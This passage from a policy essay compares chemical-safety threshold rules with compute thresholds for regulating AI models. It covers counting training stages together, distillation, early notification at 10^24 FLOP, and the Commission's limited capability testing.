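A finished model can also be copied without further training, so a thousand copies count the same as one, whereas every tank of chlorine adds to the total. An operator can drop below the threshold by shipping chlorine away, but a developer cannot undo a training run, and deleting the model does not delete other people's copies.

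Compute is also measured less exactly. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent of its estimate, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25.

### Which chemical rules could help

Of the chemical rules, the one on interconnected vessels applies best to AI. OSHA counts connected tanks together without proof that one could affect the next. Similarly, an AI regulator should only have to show that a second training stage started from the first one's parameters, not how much the first stage contributed to it. Europe and California already count stages together this way for a single developer, and the European Commission could do the same for a chain of companies by adding up their successive modifications.

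Extending the presumption to distillation would be harder, because the student model gets text from its teacher, not parameters. The rule would work only if developers kept records of where the text came from. It could then follow New York's original clause and depend only on whether the teacher was above the threshold, without dividing the teacher's compute among its students.

Early notification would help with the cases just below the threshold. If the EU copied Australia's 10 percent rule, providers would notify the Commission at 10^24 FLOP. This would cover the first company in the chain and the company with the student at 3.9 × 10^24. If the latter published its synthetic data first, however, the student would count as only 9 × 10^23 and would not require notification. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of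 2024. The number has probably grown since, but a short notice takes far less work than the full set of duties.

The Commission would learn from notifications which models to examine, but not which are dangerous. An Australian inspector can assess a tank of chlorine with well-established methods, but for AI models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines left the choice of capability tests to later delegated acts.
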